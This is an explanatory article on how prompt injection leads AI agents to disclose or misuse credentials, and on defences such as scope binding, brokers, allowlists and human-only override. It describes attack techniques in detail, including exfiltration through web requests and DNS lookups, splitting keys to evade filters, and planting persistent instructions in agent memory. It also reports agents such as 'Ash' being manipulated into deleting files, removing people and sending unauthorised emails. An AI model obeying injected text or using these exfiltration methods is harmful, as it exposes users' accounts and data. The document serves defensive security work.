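# Protecting AI agents' credentials from prompt injection with scope binding and human-only override

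## How AI agents hold credentials and why injected text can reach them

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a browser, a command line or calls to online services. Many of the tasks people give agents happen inside somebody's account, so the agent needs a credential. A credential is anything that lets its holder act with someone's authority at a service, such as a password, API key, access token or session cookie. The agent also reads web pages, emails and project files that strangers may have written. A stranger who plants instructions in such text can sometimes get the model to follow them, and those instructions may be to reveal or misuse the credential.

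Scope binding and human-only override are defences that work from outside the model. Scope binding limits where, or for what, an agent can use a credential, and software other than the model enforces that limit. Under human-only override, only an authenticated person can permit a use that the binding forbids, and they must do so through a channel the agent cannot operate. The case for both defences is based on how agents run and where their credentials are kept.

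### One step of an agent

A language model by itself only generates text, so an agent needs a surrounding program, called the harness, to turn some of that text into action. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process for Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent that runs on the user's computer. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this shell command". The harness executes the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating the cycle until the model returns a final answer. A single user request can take hundreds of tool calls.

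In Bolin's example, a user wants a diagram added to a project's README, the file that introduces a software project to newcomers. The model needs to read the file to edit it, so it proposes a command that prints the README. The harness runs the command and includes the file's text in the next prompt, so the model's input now contains text from the README's author as well as the user's request. Everything the model receives in a given query is called its context. Each new prompt begins with the whole of the previous one, so the README's text stays in the context until the conversation grows so long that the harness replaces it with a condensed version. A credential that enters the context stays there in the same way.

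### Credentials and where they lie

*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the credentials found in agent add-ons into nine kinds. Three of them give access to online services: API keys, database logins, and OAuth tokens, which give a program limited access to an account without the account's password. Others are passwords, encryption keys, and the private keys that computers use to prove their identity to each other. The rest are session tokens (including the cookies that websites use to recognise a logged-in browser), secrets for checking automated messages between services, and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets.

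Many of these are bearer credentials, which work for whoever presents them. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) describes bearer tokens this way. This suits automated programs, which only have to attach the token to a request. But anyone who copies the token can also do whatever its owner can, within any limits the token places on its use.

The crudest way to give an agent a credential is to put it in the prompt. If a user pastes a key into the conversation, or a developer writes it into the standing instructions, the model reads the key as text and can repeat it in any answer or tool call.

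More often the credential sits in an environment variable, a named value that the operating system gives to a program and usually to every program it starts. The model does not see these values at first, but a one-line command can print them, and the harness then adds the output to the context. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* lists keys for Amazon's cloud, GitHub and Anthropic among the variables an agent can inherit. GitHub lets users deliberately pass secrets to its Copilot cloud agent so that it can reach private collections of software packages. Keeping secrets in a secure store does not help if they end up in the environment, because code that the agent writes can still read them there, as OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns. OpenAI's *Cloud environments* describes one remedy, in which ordinary variables last for the whole task, but secrets reach only the scripts that prepare the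 machine, and the system removes them before the agent starts.

Files can expose credentials in a similar way. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* lists many that commonly hold credentials, including `.env` files with API keys and database passwords, Git passwords in plain text, and configuration files for the large cloud services. Read permission is enough to expose them, so an agent that can't edit a project can still print its `.env` file.

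In a browser session, the agent can use a credential without reading it, because the browser automatically attaches the cookie to each request. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an agent that views pages, clicks and types inside the user's own browser, so websites treat its actions as the logged-in user's. Brave's *Agentic Browser Security* reports that the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser had the user's full privileges at every site where the user was logged in, potentially including banks and private email. In ordinary browsers, the same-origin policy stops one site from reading another's pages and cookies. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, a study of seven browsers with built-in agents, found that in the least restrictive designs a malicious site could get around this policy by injecting instructions into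 the agent.

A credential broker is a program outside the agent that holds credentials and adds them to permitted requests, which keeps them out of both the context and the environment. In the other places credentials are kept, except the browser session, the model needs only one tool call to read any credential its code can read.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that an attacker gets into a model's input so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. Simon Willison coined the term in 2022, naming it after SQL injection, an attack on databases. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, complains that people confuse it with jailbreaking, in which a user tricks a model into producing something its maker forbids. Prompt injection harms the user, or whoever's authority the agent acts under, but developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss it as an embarrassment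 for the model's vendor.

In direct injection, the attacker's text arrives as the user's message, though the user may be someone other than the attacker. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in which a researcher emailed an employee and persuaded them to launch the company's coding agent with a ready-made prompt. One of the prompt's routine-looking steps sent out the contents of a credentials file. In indirect injection, the attacker's text arrives in content that the agent reads while doing something else.

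*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing the prompt, but an application that fetches web pages or emails lets other people write part of the prompt. The paper demonstrated attacks on Bing's chat service, code-completion tools and applications built by the researchers. An attacker can leave injected text on a public page or in a code repository for a model to retrieve, or email it to an assistant that processes the inbox. Text hidden from human readers of a page still affected Bing's sidebar. Images can also carry instructions, and a short injection can direct the model to fetch a longer one. The paper lists credential theft among the consequences.

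### Why models do not reliably separate instructions from data

Databases had a comparable problem, SQL injection, which parameterised queries have largely solved. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into an input such as the name field of a web form, and the database runs them. With a parameterised query, the program marks the name as a value, and the database engine never interprets a value as a command, whatever it contains.

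Language models do not separate instructions from data, David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The software converts the whole prompt into one sequence of tokens, numbers that stand for pieces of text, and the model predicts the next token from all those before it. When a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV, the request and the CV become part of the same sequence, so the model may treat a hidden line in the CV asking for approval as part of the request.

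Developers can make prompt injection fail more often by giving prompts structure, marking off outside content, or training a model to disregard commands inside that content. In Codex, for example, every prompt item carries a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in descending order of priority), as Bolin explains. But the model weighs these signals along with everything else in the prompt, and no mechanism guarantees that it weighs them correctly. David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection in the way that parameterised queries mitigate SQL injection. OpenAI has also called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as Fortune (2025) reported. Neither statement gives a failure rate for a particular model. A low rate may be acceptable for an agent that summarises articles, but much less so for one that could leak a credential in a single failure.

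### The confused deputy

The problem of users tricking a program into misusing its permissions predates language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code into runnable form, kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write files there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked only that the compiler had permission to write there, so it allowed the write, and the billing records were lost.

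Hardy argued that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the company and the user, and had no way to specify which one it was using for a particular file. This made it a confused deputy, a program that someone with less authority tricks into using its own authority for them. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both names a file and authorises access to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, but could not give it one for the billing file without having one.

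An agent with a credential is in the compiler's position, except that there is no fixed list of inputs that might confuse it. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable" deputy and says designers should focus on limiting the harm it can do. An agent can also give its credential away, whereas the Tymshare user got the compiler to use its permission but never obtained the permission itself.

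### Disclosure and misuse

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in an open-source project. The agent runs on the developer's computer, where an environment variable holds an access token for a code-hosting service such as GitHub. Anyone with the token can read and write all of the developer's repositories, including private ones. The agent opens the project's README to learn how to run the tests. A stranger has added instructions to the README, and the model follows them.

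The instructions might have the agent print the token and send it to the attacker's server. This is disclosure, in which the attacker obtains the credential and can use it without the agent, from any computer, until it expires or somebody revokes it. The instructions might instead have the agent copy the developer's private code into a public repository. This is misuse, in which the attacker gets the agent to use a credential for an unauthorised action. The token goes only to the code-hosting service, and the attacker never sees it.

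Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026) open *SUDP* with a similar case and make the same distinction, calling the two harms extraction and misuse. Extraction gives the attacker what they call reusable authority, the ability to cause more than one operation at the service. They blame a habit they call authorization by exposure, in which developers hand an agent a secret so that it can do one thing with it. The two harms need different remedies. Hiding the token from the agent prevents its disclosure but leaves misuse as easy as before. Revoking the token shuts out a thief but does not make the published code private again. Misuse is also hard to spot afterwards because, as Anthropic observes, when a poisoned tool result has steered an agent, the log contains only a successful, authorised call.

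Willison's test for the risk of theft is the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can receive an instruction to steal private data, find the data, and send it out. The coding agent above has all three through its token, its README and its network connection. A GitHub connector that Willison describes combined them in one tool, since it could read private repositories, read public issues that anyone can file, and open pull requests. Even a request to load an image can carry data out.

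Willison advises against combining all three parts of the trifecta. OpenAI's "logged out mode" for Atlas removes one part by letting the agent browse without the user's credentials, and Willison quotes the company recommending it whenever the task does not require an account. Credentials can be misused even without the full trifecta. An agent that reads untrusted text and holds a token with write permission can delete the developer's work, even if it cannot send the attacker anything.

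### How often ordinary add-ons leak credentials

Credentials also leak through carelessness. Chen and colleagues looked for such leaks in agent skills, which are packages of written instructions, usually with scripts, that a user installs to give an agent a new ability. Many skills run directly on the user's computer with all the privileges of the program that launched them, so a skill that fetches weather forecasts can also read cloud passwords.

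In February 2026, the team took a snapshot of the 170,226 skills on SkillsMP, a public marketplace, and randomly sampled 17,022. They searched the sampled skills' instructions and code for suspicious credential handling, which left 3,156 candidates. They ran each candidate in an isolated container under Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using fake credentials with traceable markers. Each ran three times on an ordinary task and three times with an injected instruction in the content it processed. After these runs, 1,427 skills still looked suspicious, and three reviewers compared their behaviour with their documentation. They judged 907 benign, 437 careless and 83 malicious. The last two groups, 520 skills that leaked credentials, were 3.1% of the sample.

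The careless skills had 1,371 separate faults between them. A skill can appear in more than one row.

| Fault | Where the credential ends up | Faults | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information exposure | Console logs, debugging output, service responses | 1,007 | 352 |
| Hardcoded credentials | Source code, documentation, configuration files | 249 | 107 |
| Insecure storage | Command-line arguments, process parameters, web addresses | 110 | 77 |
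| Artifact leakage | Shell history, temporary files, caches | 5 | 5 |

The most common fault is a line that a developer adds to print a token, to check that the login works, and forgets to remove. In an ordinary program, the token would appear on the developer's screen. When an agent runs the code, the harness captures the output and puts it in the model's context. One skill for Google Workspace printed both its access token and the refresh token that obtains new ones. Hardcoded credentials usually belong to the skill's developer, and anyone who downloads the skill can read them without using an agent. After developers deleted these credentials from their repositories, the same secrets remained in more than 50 independent copies.

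Of the 437 careless skills, 200 leaked without an attacker, in at least two of their three ordinary runs. The other 237 leaked under injection and in at most one ordinary run. Chen and colleagues also write that 466 of the 520 skills leak during normal execution. That is hard to reconcile with those counts, because only 283 skills leaked in two or more ordinary runs, even with the malicious ones included. Their broad definition of a leak covers any exposure that the skill neither declares nor needs, so a token in the model's context counts even if no attacker has it yet. Such exposure still saves an attacker the step of finding the token. The 3.1% may be too low for this marketplace, because the code analysis followed credentials only within single functions and only in Python and JavaScript.

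### What the attacker controls

The attackers behind the 83 malicious skills did not need prompt injection, because users installed and ran their code. Scope binding and human-only override assume a weaker attacker who controls only content. This attacker can publish a web page, send an email, file an issue or edit a README, and so choose some of the text that a tool returns. The attacker cannot reach the harness, the broker, the rules that govern each credential or the user's own devices.

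A successful injection can turn this weak position into a strong one. David C advises designers to consider the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. For an agent with a command line, that includes the attacker running any code they choose. Yu and colleagues go further and assume the attacker fully controls the agent and the network, so that no protection depends on the model resisting injection.

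Project files that an attacker writes can also set an agent's policy. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of flaws in Claude Code that attackers could exploit before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a repository contained a settings file that defined a command, and Claude Code ran the command at startup, before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic changed Claude Code so that it doesn't read such settings until the user accepts the folder. The rules that bind a credential need the same protection, because an attacker who controls only content can change them if they are stored in a file that a stranger or the agent can write to.

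## How injected instructions lead to disclosure or misuse

An attacker can steal a credential through prompt injection only if the model reads and follows the injected text, the agent's tools can reach the credential, and a channel is open to send it out. To misuse the credential without stealing it, the attacker only needs the model to follow the text and the agent to have permission for some action that helps the attacker. Defenders can stop either attack by blocking any one of its conditions, but some are much easier to block than others.

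### The steps of disclosure

The coding agent in the earlier example opens a README containing a stranger's instructions. It could avoid this attack by never opening strangers' files, but it would then be of little use on open-source projects. If it has to read them, blocking the attack at this step depends on the model ignoring the instructions, which is unreliable.

If the model follows the injected instructions, it next has to get the token. Here that takes one command, because the token is in an environment variable. A credential broker would stop the attack at this step, and so would a sandbox (a confined environment for the agent's code) that blocks access to the places where credentials are kept. Anthropic points out that a credential that never enters the sandbox cannot be leaked from it by an attacker, a user or the model itself. But some credentials aren't stored in a file or variable.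 Cloud platforms often run a metadata service that gives temporary credentials to programs on a machine that request them, so a developer who has removed every key file may still have left this source open.

The token then has to reach the attacker. The agent can put it in the address of a web request to the attacker's server or post it in a public comment. If the attacker is chatting with the agent, as can happen with a customer-support bot, the agent can include the token in its reply. An egress allowlist, which limits the destinations an agent's environment may connect to, blocks requests to the attacker's server but may miss less obvious channels, such as domain name system (DNS) lookups. A computer uses DNS to look up a website's name before connecting to it, and an attacker who runs the server that answers the lookup can receive data hidden in the name. Unit 42, the research team of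 the security company Palo Alto Networks, used this method to get around the sandbox for running code in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a platform for running agents on Amazon's cloud.

Once the attacker has the token, its permissions determine how much damage they can do before it expires or the developer revokes it.

### The steps of misuse

To misuse a credential, an attacker only needs injected text that gets the model to request an action the agent is allowed to take, such as forwarding a private email through a tool that already holds the token it needs. The request goes to the right service with a valid credential, so a broker or egress allowlist that checks only the destination will not stop it.

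Narrower permissions prevent this kind of misuse. An agent with read-only access to a database cannot delete records, whatever text it reads, and Anthropic says companies can deploy such an agent far more broadly than one that writes to a live system. But a read-only agent also cannot do legitimate tasks that involve writing. If an agent needs write access, software outside the model can check the details of each request, such as the recipient of an email, or a person can approve the request. These checks have to distinguish the action the user wanted from a similar one the attacker wanted, which is harder than blocking an unknown server.

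Attackers can also supply their own credential. In one case, hidden instructions led Anthropic's Claude Cowork agent to upload a user's files to an attacker's account at a permitted domain.

### The user as the route of injection

Users can also enter the injected text themselves. In an Anthropic exercise in February 2026, an employee launched Claude Code with a prompt from a researcher's email. The prompt contained instructions to read the file that holds a user's AWS credentials, encode its contents and send them to an outside address. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent out the credentials 24 times.

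All three conditions for disclosure held. The employee had pasted the instructions into the agent, the agent could read the credentials file, and the network did not block the outgoing data. The employee had permission to use both the agent and the credentials, so the attacker did not have to break into anything.

Injected instructions can arrive through the user, because the person who submits a prompt may not have written it. People copy setup guides and troubleshooting steps from colleagues and websites, often without reading each line closely. Anthropic's defences inside the model look for actions that depart from what the user wants. In this case the theft was part of what the user appeared to want, so a classifier (a model that screens for suspicious behaviour) had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic adds that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same.

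The 24 out of 25 figure is the success rate of one prompt that had already worked, so it does not indicate how often other prompts would succeed or how many employees would fall for the email. But it does mean that training a model to distrust web pages and files would not prevent this kind of attack. Anthropic concludes that the only effective defence here is the environment, where egress controls block the request and file restrictions keep the credentials out of reach, regardless of who wrote the prompt.

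After the exercise, the team shared the working prompt on the company's Slack, and someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. The prompt had been used as a direct injection, but those agents could now encounter it as an indirect one. The team added a traceable marker to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked it up.

### Leaks behind a harmless answer

In Anthropic's exercise, the employee could have read the malicious step before running it. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that gives the user no such chance. Many assistants automatically fetch a preview of any link in a conversation and add the page's title, description and text to the model's context. The description sits in the page's code, so someone who asks for a summary may never see it. The eBay researchers call it "silent egress" when data leaves through an agent's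 network requests while its visible answer looks harmless.

In one experiment, an assistant was built around Qwen2.5 7B, a small model running on local hardware. Its context contained the sensitive data and only minimal standing instructions. The user always asked it to summarise a page. The page contained an instruction to make a web request that included the user's API key, presented as a routine connectivity check. A separate server stood in for the attacker's and recorded what it received.

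The team put the instruction in a page's title, description, body or link text. The agent reached the page directly or through redirects, and the instruction was to send the secret in one request or in four pieces. The team ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for 480 runs. In 423 of them (88.1%), at least one request reached the attacker's server. This happened in 238 of the 240 runs that used a single request and 185 of the 240 that used pieces. In 120 runs with harmless pages, the agent never contacted that server.

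In 95% of the successful attacks, the assistant's final answer showed no sign of the leak. The user asked for a summary and received one. A safety check that reads only the answer would therefore miss nearly all of these attacks, but a log of network requests would show them.

Splitting the secret is meant to defeat filters that look for a whole key in one request. Lan and colleagues report that it cut leakage in the first request by 73%, from 96.7% of runs to 26.3%. That figure is doubtful because they report a lower rate, 15.8%, for the first three requests. They count a run if any fragment of the secret appears within a given number of requests, so including more requests cannot lower the rate. They also count a run as successful if any request arrives, so the 185 successes may include some in which the attacker got only part of the secret.

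The team then tested each defence 30 times against the simplest version of the attack, which put the instruction in the body of the page and used a direct link and a single request.

| Defence | Model attempted the request | Request reached the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Warning in the standing instructions | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Tags marking page text as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
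| Warning and tags together | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Domain allowlist | 100% | 0% |
| Filter for suspicious web addresses | 83.3% | 0% |
| Filter for words such as "password" | 23.3% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking values | 0% | 0% |
| All of the above | 0% | 0% |

The allowlist result is the most informative because the software blocked the request every time, even though the model followed the malicious instruction in every run. The warning and the tags worked only when they changed the model's behaviour, and even together they failed in more than half the runs.

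This was an easy test for an allowlist because the researchers chose an attacker's domain that was not on the list. It confirms that the allowlist can block an unlisted destination. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might instead use a compromised listed site, or a listed site that redirects visitors elsewhere.

The results for the last two filters are hard to interpret. These filters inspect a request after the model has made it, so adding one should not change how often the model tries. But attempts fell to 23.3% with the word filter and to zero with the filter for random-looking values. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids such values when it is monitored, but they don't describe telling the model about the filter. Because the model made no attempts for the filter for random-looking values to block, the runs give no evidence that this filter works.

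The overall success rate of 88% can't be generalized to commercial products, because the secret was in plain view and the researchers tested only one small model. They call their rates a lower bound because their injections were simple and undisguised. They also argue, without testing it, that models that follow instructions better might be more vulnerable. However, Anthropic's figure for Claude Opus 4.7, about 0.1% for single attempts on a different test, suggests that some larger models resist far better. The allowlist result depends much less on the choice of model, since the block worked after the model had failed.

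Lan and colleagues also propose taint tracking, in which software would label everything that came from a web page and carry the label over to any tool call the page influenced. The software could then block a labelled request or ask the user about it. This would catch even a request containing only a four-character fragment of a key, because it depends on where the request came from, not what it contains. The team did not build or test the system for agents. One obstacle is that a model draws on its whole context when it writes a tool call, so it is hard to establish which parts influenced the call.

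### How one agent's credentials opened others

The eBay experiment exposed only one assistant's data, but a stolen credential with broad permissions can cause much wider damage. On 8 October 2026, researchers at the security firm Zenity published an attack on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore that they named AgentCorruption. *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) details how, starting from a chat with one publicly accessible agent, they could reach every AgentCore agent in the same AWS account and region (a geographical group of data centres).

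Each AgentCore agent runs in its own small virtual machine, which is meant to isolate it from other agents. Inside the machine, a metadata service supplies temporary credentials for the agent's execution role, the set of AWS permissions given to the agent's code, so developers don't have to store permanent keys. But AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* warns that any code or actor in the machine can ask for these credentials, so an agent that can make web requests can too.

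The researchers built a simple agent with a standard web-request tool and asked it in the chat to fetch the credentials and send them to their server. The agent complied, as did a version with a command-line tool. This was direct injection because the attacker wrote the chat messages. *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Flaw Allowed Attackers to Hijack AI Agents* (Eswar, 2026) reports that the researchers then copied the credentials to their own computer and confirmed that AWS accepted them. From then on, they called AWS directly, without the agent.

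How far they could go depended on the role. By default, its permissions covered AgentCore resources across the whole region, including those of other agents. Cornelißen lists what the researchers did with them:

| Permission in the default role | What the researchers did |
|---|---|
| List log groups | Found the identifiers of all agents and their memory stores |
| Read all container images (packages of an agent's code and files) | Downloaded other agents' source code and anything packaged with it |
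| Invoke any agent | Called internal agents that were never meant to be public |
| List users, sessions and events | Read private conversations |
| Create and delete events | Altered conversation histories and long-term memories |
| Retrieve stored secrets | Obtained API keys and OAuth secrets for connected services |

Although the first credential was temporary and belonged to one agent, the last permission let a thief use it to get credentials that other agents used for services outside AgentCore. If the role had been restricted to one agent's resources, the same chat message would still have exposed a credential, but the thief could have done only what that agent was allowed to do.

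Unit 42 had reported a similar problem to AWS in November 2025, in the roles that AgentCore's starter toolkit creates automatically. Its researchers showed that an attacker could combine such a role's permissions to read another agent's memory. This requires the memory store's identifier, which is hard to guess, but the role also allowed the attacker to download the other agent's container image, where a file contained the identifier. The role could also invoke every code interpreter in the account. These interpreters run code with their own permissions, so an agent with few permissions could use a more privileged interpreter as a confused deputy.

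Zenity's researchers also found a way for an attacker to keep control after the stolen credentials expired, which would happen within hours. They planted instructions in other agents' long-term memories to fetch a web address before each answer and follow the instructions there. Spcnet.it's *AgentCorruption* (2026) also describes planted instructions that forwarded users' later conversations to the attacker. Revoking the credentials alone would leave the instructions in memory, and users would keep talking to what seemed to be a familiar company agent.

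#### Amazon's response

Zenity reported the access to the metadata service on 25 December 2025 and the broad default role on 12 January 2026. From 14 February, newly deployed agents used a stricter version of the metadata service, in which a program must first send a special request for a session token. This stops a tool that can only fetch web pages. An agent with a command line can still make both requests, so the theft remains possible.

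AWS took longer to restrict the role. It closed the first report in April as "informative", and the role's permissions were unchanged when Zenity checked on 22 June. By 29 September, AWS had removed the permissions to invoke other agents, read private conversations and retrieve secrets from its central store. Zenity does not know exactly when AWS made the change.

AWS does not consider this a vulnerability. According to Cornelißen, a spokesperson told reporters that the research showed "expected and documented behavior". AWS also said that access from one account to another requires explicit authorisation, and it advised customers to give an agent no more privileges than the user who invokes it. The authorisation requirement does not address Zenity's main finding, which was about agents within a single account. AWS had documented the metadata service, but it had also given the role excessive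 permissions by default.

AWS had earlier told Unit 42 more directly that the toolkit's automatically generated roles do not follow the principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the permissions it needs, and "should never be used in a production system". After Unit 42's report, AWS added a warning to its documentation that the default roles were for development and testing. Narrower defaults protect even customers who do not read such a warning or do not replace the role.

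### Demonstrations and real attacks

In all three cases, researchers attacked their own systems or their employer's. Spcnet.it reports no sign that anyone used the AgentCore attack against a real victim. Such demonstrations are common. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) counted four research teams that broke AI agents within ten days in July 2026. Their methods included poisoned memory, and their targets included Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent. These results show that the attacks are possible, but they do not measure how often criminals use them.

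Someone attacked Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q, in July 2025. Amazon disclosed in a security bulletin that its extension for the Visual Studio Code editor contained an unapproved code change. The change carried a prompt that, according to Doyle (2025) in *Clean to Factory State*, nearly wiped AWS accounts, though the incident caused no outages or data theft. The danger was misuse rather than disclosure. The attacker altered software that users install, much as the makers of the malicious skills in Chen and colleagues' sample did, rather than just planting text for an agent to find.

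A lack of reported victims would be weak evidence that attacks are rare. A user who receives a normal summary has no reason to look for a leak, and misuse is hard to spot in logs. Disclosure is easier to discover if the organisation records outgoing requests or the service detects the use of a credential from an unfamiliar computer.

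## Rules that tell the model where a credential may go

The simplest form of scope binding is a sentence in the agent's instructions. In early 2026, Moltbook, a Reddit-style discussion site for AI agents, gave agents API keys that served as their proof of identity. The site instructed them never to send the key to another domain and to refuse any request to do so. Only the model enforces this kind of domain binding.

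### What a written rule achieves

Moltbook's users ran their own agents, many of them on OpenClaw, a program for personal assistants that can handle email, calendars and files. Tenable's *Undercover on Moltbook* describes a site with few features for people. Moltbook instead published text files telling agents how to set themselves up, when to check in and how to send messages. The agent contacted Moltbook with curl, a command-line program for web requests, and had to attach the key itself. Moltbook could not install a credential broker on its users' computers or restrict their networks, but it could add a sentence to its instructions saying where the agent may send the key.

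The Moltbook rule also gives the model a clear test, because it only has to compare the destination with one domain name, however reasonable the request sounds. If it were told only to "keep your key safe", it would have to judge whether a debugging tool or a friendly fellow agent is safe.

Explicit prohibitions seem to change how models behave. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, Leong (2026) tested agents that had a file-deletion tool by planting a forged record in their memory that claimed high authority and ordered a deletion. When the standing instructions did not forbid deletion, one such record led GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to call the tool in every trial. In a separate test where the standing instructions forbade deletion, 15 models called the tool in 1.76% of 7,500 trials. The second test also used different attack wordings, so the prohibition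 may not account for the whole difference. Leong did not test credentials, but a rule about a key is the same kind of prohibition.

### Why the rule is not a boundary

The model processes the rule along with the attacker's text and may follow either. If it follows the attacker's text, the request goes out, because the rule does not change what the agent's tools or network allow. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls such instructions "Pretty Please" prompts. It recommends them for guiding a model, but not for enforcing a policy that software could enforce. *Got a Secret?* (2026) describes a case in a simulated community of agents where an explicit instruction to redact private information failed under social pressure.

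Tran (2026), in *Lessons from Moltbook*, cites an assessment that flagged 506 prompt injection attacks in Moltbook's first 72 hours, most of them from one actor. *When Agents Talk* (2026) collected examples of hostile posts. One asked other agents for their secret API keys. The rule to send the Moltbook key only to Moltbook would tell agents to refuse if the answer went to another domain. Another post urged agents to cast upvotes with their Moltbook keys. The rule allows this misuse because voting sends the key only to Moltbook. A third offered free use of a Claude model through an unknown server that might intercept credentials. The rule does not protect an agent's keys for other services.

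The rule, read literally, doesn't stop an agent from publishing its key on Moltbook, because a post goes to the permitted domain. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) searched the site's posts and comments and found 572 strings that looked like API keys, from 101 agents. At least one had the format of an Anthropic key. The search matched patterns without testing the keys, so some may have been fake or expired.

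Moltbook itself then exposed the keys. Nolan (2026), in *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots*, reports that the security firm Wiz found that anyone who spotted a single key in the website's code could access the main database, which held about 1.5 million agents' keys. An attacker could have used them to impersonate even agents that had followed the rule. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, add that the leak included OpenAI keys that agents had shared with one another in plain text.

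### Claims the model cannot check

If a post asks agents to confirm their identity by sending their keys to a verification service, the rule clearly forbids it because the service is at another domain. An attacker therefore has to make the request look like something the rule does not cover. Deep and colleagues saw this happen with a written ban on revealing credentials. Their attacker got around the ban by asking the model to use the secrets in a task instead of stating them. In one attack, the attacker asked for a script that checked whether secrets had been removed from a text, and explained why the script needed the real values.

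A claim that Moltbook has moved to a new domain is harder to handle, because services do move, and after a real move the old rule would stop the agent from working. The agent would need to learn the new domain from somewhere, and it already took new instructions from the site. Willison quotes a setup file that told agents to fetch a page from Moltbook every four hours or more and follow it. Whoever controlled that page could replace the rule for any agent that followed its instructions.

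In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a researcher used a similar arrangement to control an agent called Ash. The researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server it managed and to save a link to the document in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and later added "holidays" on which agents should behave in particular ways. Ash followed these instructions, and tried to shut down other agents, removed people from the server and sent unauthorised emails.

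An attacker can also claim to be the owner. Another researcher changed their display name on Discord, the chat service where Ash worked, to match that of Ash's owner, Chris. Ash detected that the account's permanent ID was not Chris's and refused again in the channel where it had already refused this person's requests. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no access to the earlier conversation. This time Ash accepted the name, deleted its memory and configuration files on request, and let the researcher take over administrative access.

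### "Only your human may change this"

A developer could try to close these gaps with a second sentence that lets only the agent's owner change the rule, which is human-only override written as text. According to Tenable, Moltbook similarly required human approval for private messages, though not for most of the site's functions. If such a requirement exists only as text, the model has to decide whether a human has approved.

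The wording of a message cannot show whether the owner authorized the request. An attacker can write any sentence the owner could write, or quote a real one from an old email in which the owner approved something else. Leong points out that a claim of authority inside untrusted content is just more tokens, and the attacker chooses them. Asking the model to be suspicious gives it no more information about who wrote the message.

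The model can judge requests better when it has information that the sender does not control. Ash correctly refused the first time because Discord supplied the account ID. *Agents of Chaos* suggests putting the owner's permanent ID in the agent's standing instructions so that it can make the same check in every channel. This would have helped on Discord, but other platforms may not provide a stable ID. The model could also fail to check the ID, or an attacker could persuade it to skip the check.

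The role labels in a prompt also come from the harness, not the sender. Leong investigated whether models register these labels by training simple classifiers on the activations of four open-weight models, which are the numbers a model computes as it processes text. The classifiers identified the labelled source with 97.5–100% accuracy, but this fell to chance when Leong removed the labels and other formatting. The models evidently registered the formatting, but Leong found no sign that they could recognise a source without it. Even a correct label does not show that an instruction is safe, since the theft instructions in Anthropic's exercise with the emailed prompt carried the user's label.

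Newer models do not necessarily resist unverifiable claims of authorisation better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports that the model accepts them somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does. A reliable override needs authentication outside the model.

### How often injection succeeds

Models have become much better at resisting injected instructions, so a written rule is more useful than it was in 2025. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time in one of the tests that the security firm Gray Swan runs for developers. Anthropic reports that single attempts against Opus 4.7 succeed 0.1% of the time, but that the rate rises to 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker learns from earlier failures.

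Anthropic has since retired the test it used for Opus 4.7, because its models had reached nearly perfect scores. Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 uses a newer Gray Swan benchmark of indirect injections, which try to make an agent do irreversible harm, such as sending out private data, destroying files or making payments. The September card for Fable 5.1 uses an expanded version with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks.

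| Model and test | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 33.6% | – | 63% |
| Opus 4.7, retired test | about 0.1% | – | – | 5–6% |
| Opus 5, newer benchmark, July | 0.2% | – | 2.0% | – |
| Opus 5, expanded benchmark, September | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | – |
| Fable 5.1, expanded benchmark, September | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | – |

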